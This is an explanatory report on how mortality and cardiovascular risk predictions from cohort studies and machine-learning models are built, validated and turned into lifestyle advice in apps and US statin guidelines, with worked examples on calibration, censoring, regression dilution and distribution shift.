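# Using Machine-Learning Mortality Predictions from Cohort Studies to Guide Lifestyle Advice

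## What the models predict and how they come to be used for advice

A mortality prediction model uses facts about a person, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, to estimate the person's chance of dying within a stated number of years. Phone apps and wearable devices now show these estimates to healthy people, along with suggestions about sleep, exercise, diet or drinking. Most of the underlying evidence comes from cohort studies.

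### From a cohort to a forecast

A cohort study records people's characteristics at the start, or baseline, and then follows them for years. UK Biobank, one of the largest, mailed invitations to nine million people, according to *Plant-based diet quality, fat mass, and cardiovascular disease*, and about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 joined between 2006 and 2010. *Metabolomic and Proteomic Signatures of Cardiorespiratory Fitness for Predicting All-Cause Mortality* describes the baseline visit, at which participants filled in touchscreen questionnaires on their health habits, talked to a nurse about their medical history, had their blood pressure, height and weight measured, and gave blood, saliva and urine samples. The study can record deaths in the UK even if participants don't stay in touch, because national death registries supply the date and cause, as UK Biobank's *Health-related outcomes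 data* explains.

Researchers use the baseline measurements as the model's inputs and the registry dates as the outcome. They choose a prediction horizon, the period the forecast covers, and fit a model that estimates a new person's risk of dying within it, such as 8% within ten years. Most participants are still alive when the researchers download the data, so their records stop at the last registry update, which is called censoring. A good method has to use the years these people are known to have survived without treating what happened afterward as known.

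Cox regression, the standard statistical method, does this by comparing each person who dies with everyone still alive and under observation at that moment. It works with the hazard, the rate of dying at a given time among people who have survived until then:

hazard(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a curve that everyone shares, the x's are the person's measurements, and the β's are weights estimated from the data. The exponential of a weight is a hazard ratio. If a habit has a hazard ratio of 2, people with it die at twice the rate of otherwise similar people without it. If the ten-year risk is 3% without the habit, it is 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%, with it.

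Tree ensembles combine hundreds of small decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions such as "over 60 or not". Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums and can fit curves and interactions that nobody specified in advance. Transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, can process a medical history as a sequence of events. Delphi-2M, for example, is a transformer that forecasts future diseases and death.

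### Ranking people and getting the number right

Mortality predictions are judged separately on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who die above people who survive. Researchers measure it with the C-index, which *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* defines as the probability that, of two randomly chosen people, the one with the higher predicted risk dies sooner. The AUC applies the same idea to whether someone dies within a fixed period. On both scales, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. For example, among people given a 10% risk, about 10% should die within the predicted period.

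Suppose 300 people fall into three equal groups, and a model makes these ten-year forecasts.

| Group of 100 people | Model's forecast | Deaths in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 10% | 5 |
| Middle risk | 20% | 10 |
| High risk | 40% | 20 |

The model ranks the groups in the correct order. Its AUC is 0.66, the same as for a model that predicted the true risks of 5%, 10% and 20%, because halving every prediction doesn't change the order. (Even a perfect ordering by risk has an AUC below 1 here, because chance determines who within each group dies.) But the model predicted twice the true risk for every person. It predicted 70 deaths and 35 occurred, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.5. *Bio-Inspired Artificial Intelligence Multimorbidity Score for Human–Machine Clinical Risk Stratification*, which fitted Cox models and tree ensembles to UK Biobank data, uses this ratio as one of its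 calibration measures.

Calibration can also worsen in real data while the AUC stays the same, though less dramatically. In *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, researchers in Ontario, Canada, applied a model of one-year mortality to everyone alive in the province on 1 January 2024. The AUC stayed at 0.933, but calibration got worse because the model underestimated risk. The average error was less than a tenth of a percentage point, but so few people in a general population die in any one year that this error can be large relative to the average risk.

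For advice, calibration is at least as important as ranking. If a model doubles everyone's estimated risk, a health service can still use it to choose its thousand highest-risk patients to phone, because the ranking is unchanged. But someone deciding whether a 10% risk is worth the trouble of changing how they live needs the figure itself to be accurate.

### C-Score, a mortality score for a phone

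*Development and Validation of Risk Scores for All-Cause Mortality* (2021) shows how cohort data can be turned into a health app. Most of the team worked for the health-technology company Huma Therapeutics, and they wanted a general health score that a phone could calculate without a blood test. The score uses smoking, alcohol, sleep, resting heart rate, waist-to-height ratio, reaction time and the user's own rating of their health. The phone measures heart rate from a finger placed on its camera and waist size from photographs.

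The team based the weights on hazard ratios from published studies, not on UK Biobank data. It turned these ratios into penalties, so a user starts at 100 points and loses some for each departure from the ideal. Users can lose 31 points for poor self-rated health, the most for any item, up to 19 for alcohol and up to 13 for smoking. The team then tested the score in UK Biobank, where 16,188 of the 420,560 people with complete data died during follow-up of up to 13.9 years.

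The score alone had a C-index of 0.66 for death within ten years. A Cox model that combined the score with age had a C-index of 0.74 and was well calibrated. Replacing the score with the seven raw measurements left the C-index at 0.74, as did adding sex, ethnicity and interactions.

The score and the raw measurements tie on the C-index, but they weight the habits very differently. The points system penalizes heavy drinking more than heavy smoking. In the Cox model fitted to the raw measurements, the published coefficients imply that smoking twenty cigarettes a day multiplies the hazard by about 3.9, while drinking fifty units of alcohol a week multiplies it by only about 1.5. A user who both smokes and drinks would get a different idea of what to tackle first from each version, and the C-index gives no basis for choosing between them.

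The team also tried two machine-learning methods. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a person according to what happened to the 100 most similar people, reached an AUC of 0.72. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates those who died from those who lived, also did no better than the Cox model. Because fewer than 5% of participants had died, the team had to remove survivors from the training data until they made up only half of it. This can help a classifier rank people, but its raw outputs then reflect a population in which half of people die within ten years. Those outputs would need correcting before anyone could read them as risks, and the study reports only the AUC for these methods.

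These results do not show that machine learning is worse in general, and the C-Score team stated that theirs was not a formal comparison. They chose the two algorithms partly because a user could follow an explanation of them, used a handful of variables picked by hand, and validated the algorithms differently from the Cox models. More inputs do help. The C-Score paper cites a 2019 study by Weng and colleagues that started from 60 candidate predictors in UK Biobank and got 0.751 from a Cox model, 0.783 from a random forest and 0.79 from a neural network. That gain was modest, and it came with inputs such as air pollution and neighbourhood deprivation, which a user can do little about. The C-Score team deliberately gave up some accuracy to focus on things people might change. They also made clear that they had not validated the score as a "causal prediction model", one whose weights can be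 read as the effect of changing a habit.

### Products that turn a forecast into years

Consumer products tend to report an age instead of a percentage. In the C-Score study, each year of age multiplied the hazard by about 1.09, and each ten-point improvement in the score multiplied it by 0.67. Dividing the logarithms of these two numbers shows that a ten-point improvement offsets about four and a half years of age, so an app could tell a 50-year-old who gained ten points that their risk now resembles that of someone aged 45 or 46.

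WHOOP, which sells a wearable sensor with a subscription app, uses published hazard ratios to estimate a user's "WHOOP Age" in its Healthspan feature. *The WHOOP Healthspan Feature* (Lee, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The feature looks up a hazard ratio for each of nine measurements, including sleep, steps, strength training and resting heart rate, rather than using a machine-learning model trained on deaths. It then corrects for overlap, so that fitness does not count twice when it affects both heart rate and oxygen uptake. Because the death rate rises by roughly 10% with each year of adult age, the company converts each hazard ratio HR into 10 × ln(HR) years, so a hazard ratio of 1.5 adds about four years. The sum gives the WHOOP Age, and a second figure, "Pace of Aging", projects how it will change if the patterns of the last 30 days continue for six months. WHOOP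 also tells members to keep regular sleep and wake times and to do both cardiovascular and strength exercise. The page that gives this advice describes the feature as "for wellness purposes only and not for medical use".

The comparison person in this calculation meets every health recommendation, which most people do not. Lee and colleagues estimate that a typical 30-year-old American man would therefore get a WHOOP Age about six years above his real age, and a typical woman about seven and a half years above hers, even though their risk of death is, by definition, typical for their age. WHOOP Age measures how far a user is from the comparison person, but a user could easily mistake it for an estimate of their own risk of dying.

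The company has not tested WHOOP Age against deaths either. It compared WHOOP Age with members' answers to a health questionnaire. The averages moved in the expected direction, from about four years older than real age for people in "poor" health to nearly five years younger for those in "excellent" health. But members whose only reported condition was cardiovascular, a category that included heart attack, stroke and high blood pressure, came out on average half a year younger than their real age. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the cohort studies behind their hazard ratios do not establish causation, and they warn against using WHOOP Age to predict life expectancy. They also chose not to add years for sleeping more than nine hours, because although people who do so die at higher rates, long sleep may be a symptom of illness.

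Elfie, a free health app, starts from its own mortality model. In *Development and Validation of an Accessible Tiered Biological Age Model*, Toh and Legourd fitted Cox models to a US national health survey linked to death records, then divided each weight by the weight for age to convert it into years. In the simpler version, one point on their smoking scale multiplies the hazard by 1.51 and one year of age multiplies it by 1.11, so a point is equivalent to about four years. A pack-a-day smoker scores 2.5 points higher than someone who never smoked, so the model estimates their biological age as about ten years older.

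The C-index was 0.86 to 0.87 in a later round of the same survey, compared with 0.74 for C-Score in UK Biobank. These figures aren't directly comparable because the survey covered adults aged 20 and over, while UK Biobank recruited only people aged 40 to 69. It is much easier to rank an 80-year-old's risk of death above a 25-year-old's than to rank the risks of two people in their fifties. The write-up also gives inconsistent numbers of deaths for the simpler model, with 2,164 in most places and 6,844 in another.

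The app also differs somewhat from the model that Toh and Legourd tested. Body mass index, LDL cholesterol and alcohol showed no independent link with death in their data, but they kept all three in the app. They had good reason to keep LDL, since trials show that lowering it prevents heart attacks and strokes. They attributed the missing link to treatment and to who survives long enough to enter the survey. They kept alcohol mainly so that users could see and reduce their drinking. The app adds measures that the survey never collected, such as heart-rate variability and stages of sleep, and it caps the gap between real and biological age at twelve years "to protect credibility". These choices may be sensible for motivating people, but they mean that the published accuracy figures are for a different calculation from the one the app uses.

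Death Clock goes furthest by predicting the date of a user's death. According to its 2026 App Store description, the prediction comes from an AI model built on US government data, mortality research and the user's answers. The app then offers a plan covering diet, exercise, supplements and screening, with the promise that "every healthy change feeds back into your Life Clock". The description gives no accuracy figures. One reviewer, a 52-year-old who had survived leukaemia and hoped to reach 65, complained that the app had no entry for their type of cancer and predicted they would die in 2071. A single review proves little, but it shows how a forecast can fail when the inputs leave out the most important fact about the user.

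All three products recalculate the number when a habit changes and show the user the difference. Fitting a mortality model doesn't guarantee that this difference is the number of years the user would gain by changing, though it is easy to read that way. The C-Score paper describes another UK Biobank model, by Ganna and Ingelsson (2015), that predicted five-year mortality with a C-index of about 0.8 and whose inputs included the number of cars in the household. Car ownership can be an excellent predictor of mortality, but no one would advise buying a second car to live longer. So anyone given a forecast and a list of tips has two questions to ask: how likely is this person to die within the horizon if life goes on as usual, and how would that chance change if the person changed a habit?

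## How the length of follow-up shapes a prediction

A forecast such as "8% within ten years" involves three lengths of time that are easy to confuse. Follow-up is how long researchers have tracked whether a cohort member is alive. The prediction horizon is the period the forecast covers, here ten years. The third is how old the baseline measurement is when a member dies. Suppose a woman joined UK Biobank in March 2008, reported swimming twice a week, and died in March 2019. Her follow-up lasted eleven years, so a model with a ten-year horizon correctly counts her as a survivor. When she died, her answer about swimming was eleven years old. If she gave up swimming in 2010, the data link her death to a habit she had dropped nine years earlier.

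### Counting people whose records stop early

Cohort members join on different dates, but the death records end for all of them at about the same time. Strain, Wijndaele and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of follow-up time and analytical approaches to account for reverse causality*, used UK Biobank death records that ran to 31 January 2016 for people in England and Wales, so a participant who joined in 2006 had up to ten years of follow-up and one who joined at the end of 2010 had about five. In health-system data, follow-up can also end when people leave the system. Gauen, Petito and colleagues, in *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, checked ten-year forecasts of cardiovascular disease against the records of a Californian health plan, but the average member in their main analysis had about seven years of follow-up.

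These shorter records are censored. They are a problem for training an ordinary classifier, because every person needs a label of "died within ten years" or "survived ten years."

Suppose half of a study's 2,000 participants joined ten years ago and the other half joined five years ago. In both groups, 10% die in the first five years, and 20% of the survivors die in the next five. The true ten-year risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

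| | Joined ten years ago | Joined five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Died in years 1 to 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Died in years 6 to 10 | 180 | still in the future |
| Alive when the data end | 720 | 900 |

The data contain 380 deaths. A developer who labels the 900 recent joiners as survivors gets a ten-year risk of 380 out of 2,000, or 19%. Dropping those 900 people gives 380 out of 1,100, or about 35%, because it removes the recent joiners who survived but keeps those who died.

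Survival methods avoid both errors by using each person only for the years in which researchers observed them. In the first five years 200 of 2,000 people died, which is 10%. In the next five, 180 of the 900 people still under observation died, which is 20%. Multiplying the two survival probabilities gives back the true 28%. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Gauen and colleagues used for their observed risks. Cox regression and its machine-learning relatives do something similar for individuals, by way of the cumulative hazard H(t), the sum of the hazard over all the years up to t:

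risk(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t))

In the example, the hazard is about 0.021 a year for the first five years and 0.045 a year for the next five. The cumulative hazard H(10) is therefore 5 × 0.021 + 5 × 0.045 = 0.33, and the 10-year risk is 1 − exp(−0.33), or 28%. A hazard ratio multiplies H(t), not the risk.

A classifier can reach the same 28% if the developer weights the records. Only half of the people who survive to year five are observed after it, so each of the 900 people with a longer record counts twice, once for themselves and once for a similar person whose record stopped. The 200 people who died in the first five years count once, and the 900 censored records are not counted. The weighted total is 200 + 2 × 900 = 2,000 people, of whom 200 + 2 × 180 = 560, or 28%, died. The test data need the same weighting, because a censored person has no ten-year outcome to compare with the prediction.

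Both methods assume that people whose records stop have the same risk as similar people whose records continue. This is usually true when records stop at a death registry's fixed cut-off date, but it may not be when people leave a health plan, for instance because they became too ill to keep the job that provided their insurance.

How much the error matters depends on how many records stop early. *Literature‐informed ensemble machine learning* offers a mild case.

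The study built a three-year forecast of kidney disease in people with type 2 diabetes, and the records of 1,895 patients (10.1%) ended before three years were up. Leaving these patients out changed the AUC by less than 0.01. After simulating heavier censoring, the researchers suggested using only survival models once censoring exceeds 25%. But the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it could stay the same in the example above, even though dropping the censored records raises the average risk by about a quarter.

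Machine learning can handle censoring well. In *Predicting cardiovascular risk from national administrative databases*, a New Zealand study, neural networks that account for censoring had better calibration and discrimination for five-year cardiovascular risk than Cox models did. Follow-up time should not be an input, though. In *Discrete-Time Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Mortality Prediction* (2026), adding it raised the AUC from about 0.74 to at least 0.97, because follow-up time depends on when the patient dies.

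### How an old measurement weakens an association

A cohort study usually records a habit once, and the model then uses that record for the whole follow-up. *Accelerometer-derived "weekend warrior" physical activity pattern and all-cause mortality*, a recent UK Biobank study, used wrist sensors instead of questionnaires but still had only seven days of movement data to represent years of behaviour.

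People's activity levels change over time, and their reports of them are imprecise to begin with. Saint-Maurice, Coughlan and colleagues (2019) used data from 315,059 older Americans who recalled how active they had been at four stages of life (*Association of Leisure-Time Physical Activity Across the Adult Life Course*). About 31% had become less active over the years and 13% more active. In a parallel group of 870 people who answered the same question twice, six months apart, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.52 to 0.55. The question covered past periods such as ages 15 to 18, which could not have changed between the two surveys, so most of that disagreement must be imprecision.

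As a result, the people who report the most exercise at baseline include some who were having an unusually active month and some who rounded up. Their usual activity is closer to the average than their answer suggests. The real difference in death rates between active and inactive people gets spread over an exaggerated difference in activity, and the estimated slope comes out too shallow. Epidemiologists call this regression dilution:

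observed slope = true slope × reliability ratio

The slope here is the weight β from the Cox model, which is the logarithm of the hazard ratio. To estimate the reliability ratio, researchers measure some of the participants again years later. If people who were ten units above the mean at baseline average five units above it when remeasured, the ratio is 0.5.

In *Underestimation of risk associations due to regression dilution in long-term follow-up*, Clarke, Shipley and colleagues estimated how much a single baseline measurement of blood pressure or cholesterol underestimates its true association with risk. They used measurements that the Framingham Study in Massachusetts repeated every two years for 30 years and a 26-year resurvey of men in London. The association was underestimated by about a third in the first decade, half in the second and two-thirds in the third, so a true hazard ratio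 of 2 would look like 1.59, then 1.41, then 1.26.

Reported exercise is even less stable. Strain and colleagues compared UK Biobank participants' answers at baseline with their answers at later visits and found a slope of 0.49 after a median of 4.4 years and 0.39 after 7.6 years. A smaller group who returned within three years had a slope of only 0.2, so the slope does not simply fall with time. The hazard ratio for death was 0.86 for each standard deviation of activity, measured on a logarithmic scale. Dividing its logarithm by 0.49 gives a corrected hazard ratio of about 0.74, a much larger apparent benefit. However, the 0.86 also has a bias that overstates the benefit, and this correction does not remove it.

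The diluted slope is the right one for a pure forecast, because a new user also gives a single imprecise answer and may change later. When the user's data are better than the cohort's, the diluted slope gives them too little weight. This happens, for example, when an app applies a hazard ratio from a one-off questionnaire to a month of sensor readings. Someone who wants to know the effect of a lasting change of habit needs to start from the undiluted slope, which a standard prediction model does not contain.

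Researchers can also remeasure participants during follow-up and update the inputs. In the Norwegian cohort behind *Atherosclerotic Risk Factors and Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Venous Thromboembolism*, updating raised the hazard ratio of smoking for heart attack from 1.80 to 2.08, while the estimates for blood pressure and blood fats, which had varied little, barely changed. Updating helps in estimating an association, but it can't be applied directly to a forecast because nobody making a prediction today knows whether the user will still smoke in seven years.

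### When one hazard ratio covers many years

A Cox model normally gives each input a single hazard ratio for the whole follow-up. *Standardised survival probabilities*, a paper on reporting survival models, describes this assumption as often unrealistic. Exercise in UK Biobank illustrates the problem. Strain and colleagues fitted the same model four times to about 453,000 people, cutting off follow-up at different points.

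| Follow-up | Deaths | Hazard ratio for exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 806 | 0.73 |
| 2 years | 2,102 | 0.79 |
| 4 years | 5,509 | 0.84 |
| 7 years (median) | 12,277 | 0.86 |

Each row includes the deaths in the rows above it, so the hazard ratio changes more over time than it appears to. A rough calculation that weights each period by its deaths gives a hazard ratio of 0.73 in the first year, 0.83 in the second, and about 0.87 to 0.88 from the third year on. The overall ratio of 0.86 combines these and overstates the association for most of the period.

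The association probably fades with longer follow-up because of reverse causation, in which illness changes a habit, so that the habit predicts death without causing it. For example, people with an undiagnosed cancer may stop going to the gym and then die within months. Regression dilution could also make the association fade, since people's original answers describe them less well over time. But when Strain and colleagues excluded everyone who had cardiovascular disease or cancer at baseline and everyone who died in the first two years, the hazard ratio was 0.90 at four years and 0.88 at seven. The association no longer faded, which is hard to explain if regression dilution were the main cause.

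Nobody knows how many early years of follow-up are enough to remove. *Accelerometer-measured physical activity and sedentary time in a cohort of US adults*, which followed people for up to 13 years, reports a weaker association after excluding deaths in the first five, but acknowledges that no data supported choosing five years in particular. When Saint-Maurice and colleagues excluded the first two years in their study of older Americans, the results changed little, perhaps because follow-up averaged 13.6 years and early deaths were a small part of the total.

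Pooling studies can hide the effect of follow-up length. *The dynamic association of body mass index and all-cause mortality* combined several cohorts and re-estimated the link between BMI and death with follow-up cut off at every five years from 5 to 40. The curves relating BMI to mortality hardly changed. But one survey supplied 79.5% of the participants and followed nobody for more than ten years, so the later cut-offs left most of the data unchanged. Without that survey, the curves changed shape more clearly as follow-up increased.

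### Accuracy at different horizons

If many deaths early in follow-up result from illness already under way, they should be easier to predict than later ones. Recent mortality models mostly show this pattern, though the differences are often small. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Development of Age‐ and Sex‐Specific Metabolomics‐Based Biological Ageing Clocks*, predicted death from small molecules in the blood of 209,144 UK Biobank participants. In participants held back from training, the model that used only these molecules had a C-index of 0.685 at five years and 0.679 at ten. In a German cohort, the values were 0.673 and 0.662. In *Explainable machine learning model of coronary artery disease combined with diabetes*, the AUC for death fell from 0.824 at three years to 0.813 at five and 0.798 at eight, but the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely.

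The pattern may not hold when developers optimize a model for a long follow-up. *Explainable artificial intelligence model predicting the risk of all-cause mortality* (2025) describes a model for people with type 2 diabetes whose AUC on test data was 0.86 for death within five years, 0.80 within ten and 0.84 within fifteen. The developers had optimized it for death within 16.8 years and cautioned that it was less reliable for short-term forecasts.

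The best inputs can also differ by horizon. Koziar, Whetton and Geifman (2025), in *A plasma-based protein signature association with all-cause mortality*, looked for blood proteins that predict death in 38,150 UK Biobank participants. SERPINA1, the protein with the highest hazard ratio for death within five years, was not in the panel they chose for ten years. Adding proteins one by one raised the AUC to about 0.68 at five years but only 0.64 at ten. Both figures look low because the researchers matched each person who died with a survivor of similar age, sex, deprivation and number of chronic conditions, so differences in age and illness could contribute little to the AUC. The 2,100 deaths within ten years include the 769 within five, so the AUC for the later deaths alone may well be lower than 0.64.

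The reported accuracy of Delphi-2M, a transformer that forecasts diseases and death, depends on how far ahead it predicts. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) report an AUC of 0.97 for death as the next event in a person's record. People who are already very ill account for much of that accuracy, and the researchers note that next-event predictions often reflect an acute illness in the preceding weeks or months. Averaged over all diseases, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70 when the model predicted ten years ahead. The team also used the model to simulate people's futures from age 60. It predicted 17% of diagnoses correctly in the first year and less than 14% after 20 years, compared with 12% to 13% for a guess based on age and sex alone.

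The clearest comparison of prediction horizons concerns cardiovascular disease. It uses regression equations, not machine learning, to predict heart attacks and strokes instead of death from all causes. I.M. Matters' *PREVENT equations appear superior for predicting short-term CVD risk in young adults* (2025) describes an analysis of more than 270,000 Americans aged 20 to 39. The analysis compared the American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations with the older Pooled Cohort Equations for ten-year risk, and with equations from the Framingham Heart Study for 30-year risk. The calibration figures are predicted risk divided by observed risk, so a figure above 1 means the equations predicted too many events.

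| Horizon and equations | Research cohorts | Health-plan members |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, Pooled Cohort | 3.26 | 1.73 |
| 10 years, PREVENT | 1.10 | 0.91 |

PREVENT also ranked people better at ten years. At 30 years PREVENT and the Framingham equations ranked people about equally well, but PREVENT's calibration was 0.63, so it missed more than a third of the risk, while the Framingham figure was between 0.90 and 0.99. Some of the evidence is limited, since the two research cohorts had only 33 events between them in ten years. Among health-plan members, PREVENT's calibration was good on average but only 0.54 for Black members. The Framingham equations may also have had an advantage, since some of the people in the test came from the Framingham study.

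Equations that are close to right over ten years can be badly wrong over 30, and a measure of how well they rank people by risk won't reveal the error. The length of the forecast also affects what users learn about their risk. According to *Advancing Risk Prediction for Cardiovascular Disease*, nearly half of adults with a low ten-year risk have a high 30-year risk. A ten-year forecast would give many 35-year-old smokers the impression that they have little to worry about. A longer forecast would be more useful to them but is harder to get right.

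### Recent data or long follow-up

Recent data come with short follow-up, and a disproportionate share of early deaths occur among people who were ill at the start. In the data of Strain and colleagues, people who already had cardiovascular disease or cancer at baseline made up 14% of participants but 53% of deaths in the first year and 38% of deaths over the full follow-up. A model trained on one or two years of deaths will mostly learn the signs of serious illness, which is much more useful for a hospital than for a healthy 40-year-old asking about exercise.

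Excluding deaths early in follow-up is a sensible way to reduce bias in a study of what exercise does, but it makes mortality predictions less accurate. Some of the people who use the model will be ill without knowing it, and a model trained without the deaths of such people will underestimate their risk.

Longer follow-up reduces the influence of early illness, and it is the only way to check a 30-year forecast against what happened. But in 2026, 30 years of observed outcomes can only come from people who entered a study by 1996, when smoking habits and medical care were different and death rates were higher.

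## How people advised today differ from the people the model learned from

A ten-year forecast made in 2026 covers the years up to 2036, but a model trained on UK Biobank learned only from what happened to volunteers who enrolled between 2006 and 2010. Distribution shift is any difference between the people a model learned from and the people who receive its forecasts. In the Cox formula, it can affect the measurements x, the baseline hazard h₀(t) or the weights β, and each causes a different kind of error.

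### Changes in the mix, the base rate and the weights

The mix of people changes when, for example, fewer of them smoke and more are obese. If smoking is one of the model's inputs and still doubles the death rate, a smoker still gets the right forecast, and the model correctly predicts fewer deaths overall because fewer of its users smoke. Errors arise when the model omits a risk factor that has become more or less common. Suppose obesity multiplies the hazard by 1.5 and the model has no input for body weight. If 20% of the cohort was obese, the model's baseline hazard includes an average multiplier of 1.1. If 35% of today's users are obese, the multiplier should be 1.175, so the model will predict about 6% too few deaths.

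People with the same measurements may be less likely to die now than when the cohort was studied, perhaps because hospitals treat heart attacks and cancers better. In that case, the model's weights can still be right, but its baseline hazard, h₀(t), is too high.

The link between a risk factor and death can change too. People found to have high cholesterol in a 1970s study usually continued to have it. A doctor who sees the same result today will often prescribe a cholesterol-lowering statin, so the reading predicts less excess risk than it did then. A model with the old weight ranks people with high cholesterol too high for risk. The link can even disappear from the data, as it did for LDL cholesterol in the survey that Toh and Legourd used for the Elfie app.

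A falling base rate is the easiest of these differences to calculate. If death rates at every age fall by 1.5% a year for the 20 years between a cohort's follow-up and a user's forecast, they end up at 0.985²⁰, or 0.739, of their old level. The cumulative hazard falls by the same factor, which lowers the risk.

| Model's ten-year forecast | Cumulative hazard in the model | Cumulative hazard now | True ten-year risk now |
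|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.078 | 7.5% |
| 30% | 0.357 | 0.264 | 23.2% |

The model now predicts about a third too many deaths. But its ranking of people by risk barely changes, and so neither does the AUC, which means a developer who monitored only the AUC would not notice the error.

This gradual loss of accuracy is called calibration drift. It can lead a model to overestimate or underestimate risk, and the Ontario model of one-year mortality came to underestimate it.

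### From the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT

The best-documented case of drift comes from American equations that predict the risk of heart attack and stroke. They are not machine-learning mortality models, but researchers have tested them on far more people than any such model.

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations in 2013. According to *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*, the developers fitted Cox models to four community cohorts with more than 24,000 participants aged 40 to 79. Later tests found that the equations overestimated risk in modern populations. *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic* links the need for new equations to less smoking, lower blood fats and wider use of blood-pressure drugs. Smoking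 and cholesterol were already inputs, so a drop in either should have lowered the forecasts. The overestimation must come mostly from things the equations did not measure, such as treatment that began after the baseline visit.

The American Heart Association published the replacement, PREVENT, in 2023. Its developers used data on about 3.3 million people to build the equations and another 3.3 million to test them, according to Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the current US cholesterol guideline. PREVENT covers ages 30 to 79, adds kidney function and statin use as inputs, and drops race. For the same person, it typically gives a ten-year risk 40% to 50% below the older estimate, but it ranks people by risk about equally well, according to the same guide.

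Independent tests mostly favour the newer PREVENT equations. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that they were better calibrated than the older equations and somewhat better at ranking people by risk in survey data representing 172.9 million Americans. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) found that they outperformed the older equations in 361,778 primary-care patients, overall and within racial and ethnic groups.

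The 2026 US guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered the thresholds for treatment. Under the 2018 guideline, doctors recommended a statin once ten-year risk reached 7.5% and considered one from 5%. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, give the new thresholds as 5% and 3%. Someone with a risk of 8% by the old equations would get about 4% to 5% from PREVENT, so a doctor would now discuss a statin with them instead of recommending one. The lower threshold is 3% partly because, in trials, the benefits of statins outweighed the harms once the event rate reached about 3%.

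*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey of 24,199 adults to separate the effect of changing the risk equations from the effect of changing the treatment threshold. Switching to the PREVENT equations but keeping the 7.5% threshold would have removed 10.4 million Americans from the group taking or recommended a statin. Lowering the threshold to 5% would bring back 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. Black adults lost recommendations at more than twice the overall rate, probably because the old equations assigned them a higher baseline risk on the basis of race.

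The guideline's weaker recommendations instead add 20.8 million people, mainly because doctors can now offer a statin to anyone aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. A separate analysis reported in the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) estimates the increase at nearly 25 million. So the largest expansion depends on PREVENT's 30-year forecast, which missed more than a third of the risk when researchers tested it in people under 40.

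A guideline committee can compensate for inflated forecasts by moving a threshold, but this doesn't help a person who reads "8%" in an app and takes it as their own chance of a heart attack.

### Forecasts for people who may start treatment

The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* used evidence through late 2024. In September 2025, a large study of Californian patients raised a problem with using PREVENT to decide who needs a statin.

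Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025), in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, examined 193,885 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health plan with its own pharmacy records. (This is a different Lee from the one who described WHOOP's method.) The members were 40 to 75 years old in 2013, had no cardiovascular disease or diabetes, and had not received a statin in the previous two years. The researchers calculated everyone's ten-year risk with both the PREVENT and PCE equations and followed them to the end of 2023. They kept only people who stayed in the plan for ten years or died, and dropping the censored records may slightly inflate the observed risk.

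During follow-up, 6,528 people had a heart attack or stroke, or died of coronary disease. Among members, 48.8% filled at least one statin prescription, but only 11.3% of those people had a supply more than 80% of the time. The table groups people by their PREVENT forecast.

| PREVENT forecast | Average forecast | Observed, everyone | Observed, no statin | Observed, any statin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
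| Below 5% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 9.2% | 3.8% |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| 10% or more | 12.0% | 11.6% | 17.5% | 9.3% |

(The paper prints 8.2% where the table has 9.2%, but its own confidence interval runs from 8.6% to 9.9%, and its counts of people and events imply 9.2%.)

PREVENT matched the risk in the population as a whole but underestimated it in people who took no statin. The older Pooled Cohort Equations came much closer for these untreated people. In two risk groups, they predicted average risks of 6.1% and 8.6%, and 6.2% and 8.3% of people, respectively, had an event. In the highest-risk group, they predicted 17.0%, but 13.3% had an event. They greatly overestimated risk in the whole population, predicting 8.7% when 4.5% had an event. The two models ranked people by risk equally well, with C-indexes of 0.723 for PREVENT and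 0.725 for the Pooled Cohort Equations.

A forecast can therefore be accurate for today's treated population without being accurate for someone deciding whether to act. The paper's counts imply that nearly three-quarters of people with a PREVENT forecast of 5% or more later filled a statin prescription. A health plan estimating how many heart attacks to expect should use a forecast that includes the effect of those prescriptions. That forecast is unsuitable for a 60-year-old deciding whether to start a statin, because it already includes the chance that she will start one.

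Suppose a woman's ten-year risk is 10% without a statin and 7% with one, and 70% of people like her begin soon after their check-up. An equation trained on such people will predict her risk as 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 10%, or 7.9%. If she takes that as her risk without treatment, a statin appears to lower it by 0.9 percentage points, although the real reduction is 3 points.

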